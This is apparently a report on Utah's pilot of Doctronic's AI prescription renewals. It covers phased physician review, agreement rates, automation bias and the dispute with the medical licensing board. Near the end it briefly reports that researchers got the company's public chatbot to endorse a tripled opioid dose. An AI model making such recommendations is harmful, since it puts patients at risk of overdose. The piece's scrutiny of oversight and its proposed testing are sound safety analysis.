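| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
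| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Depends on the number reviewed |

In Phase One, a physician can stop a bad renewal. In Phase Two, the prescription may already be at the pharmacy, so the review mainly limits the damage and supplies evidence. By Phase Three, reviewers do not routinely check most renewals. If ten of a month's 1,000 renewals contained a serious error, reviewers would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one in a sample of 50, and a 65% chance in a sample of 100.

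Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on how many requests its AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. It must also report complaints and any patient harm it learns about. These are the right things to measure, but the agreement sets no minimum score for moving from one phase to the next. The state could therefore count a 91% agreement rate as either a success or a failure.

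In the proposal attached to the agreement, Doctronic writes that it trained the system on established medical protocols. The state does not accept this as a substitute for physician review. Doctronic also proposes to feed clinical outcomes back into training, and the agreement doesn't require it to restart Phase One after an update, so by Phase Three the system could differ from the one physicians reviewed case by case.

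### The first results

In the pilot's first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small. Even with one request from each of the 250 patients in Phase One, physicians would have disagreed with about 16 of roughly 180 recommendations, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 86% and 95%.

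A physician might disagree only because they prefer a 30-day supply to a 90-day one, so the state's reviewers need to know how serious each disagreement was. If the same rates continued in Phase Two, physicians would object to renewals for about 65 of the 1,000 patients after the prescriptions had gone out. That would be tolerable if most of the objections were minor, but not if several concerned drug interactions.

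The reviewing physicians' agreement with the AI doesn't prove that it is safe either. They worked for the company and judged decisions the AI had already made, so automation bias may have made them more likely to agree. A stronger test would have independent physicians decide the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendations.

Doctronic's proposal cited an earlier study in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, so the result is a poor guide to the AI's performance in the pilot.

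### The dispute over the pilot

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the whole arrangement. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose and check for side effects, new drug interactions and reasons to stop treatment. Patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board also complained that the state had not consulted it first. It wanted the programme "immediately suspended", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

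KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to end a pilot of AI prescription renewals. The department said a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. When the physician and the AI disagreed, reviewers analysed the case further and scored the risk with an established academic method. The company would have to show consistent safety before Phase Two began.

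That reply answers the board's safety concern better for Phase One, when a physician still makes the final decision, than for the later phases, when a patient could receive a renewal before any physician had looked at the case. Doctronic counters that clinicians often renew routine prescriptions without contacting the patient, so its questions may be a more thorough check than some patients get now. To settle this, the state would need to compare patients' health under AI renewal and ordinary renewal, which agreement rates don't measure.

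The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, joined the dispute in June. It and its Utah chapter asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to endorse a tripled opioid dose, and the reply was that the pilot used a different system. The pilot excludes controlled substances and dose changes, but the state can rely on those exclusions only if the pilot's software enforces them whatever the model recommends. The state could test this by submitting requests that violate each exclusion.
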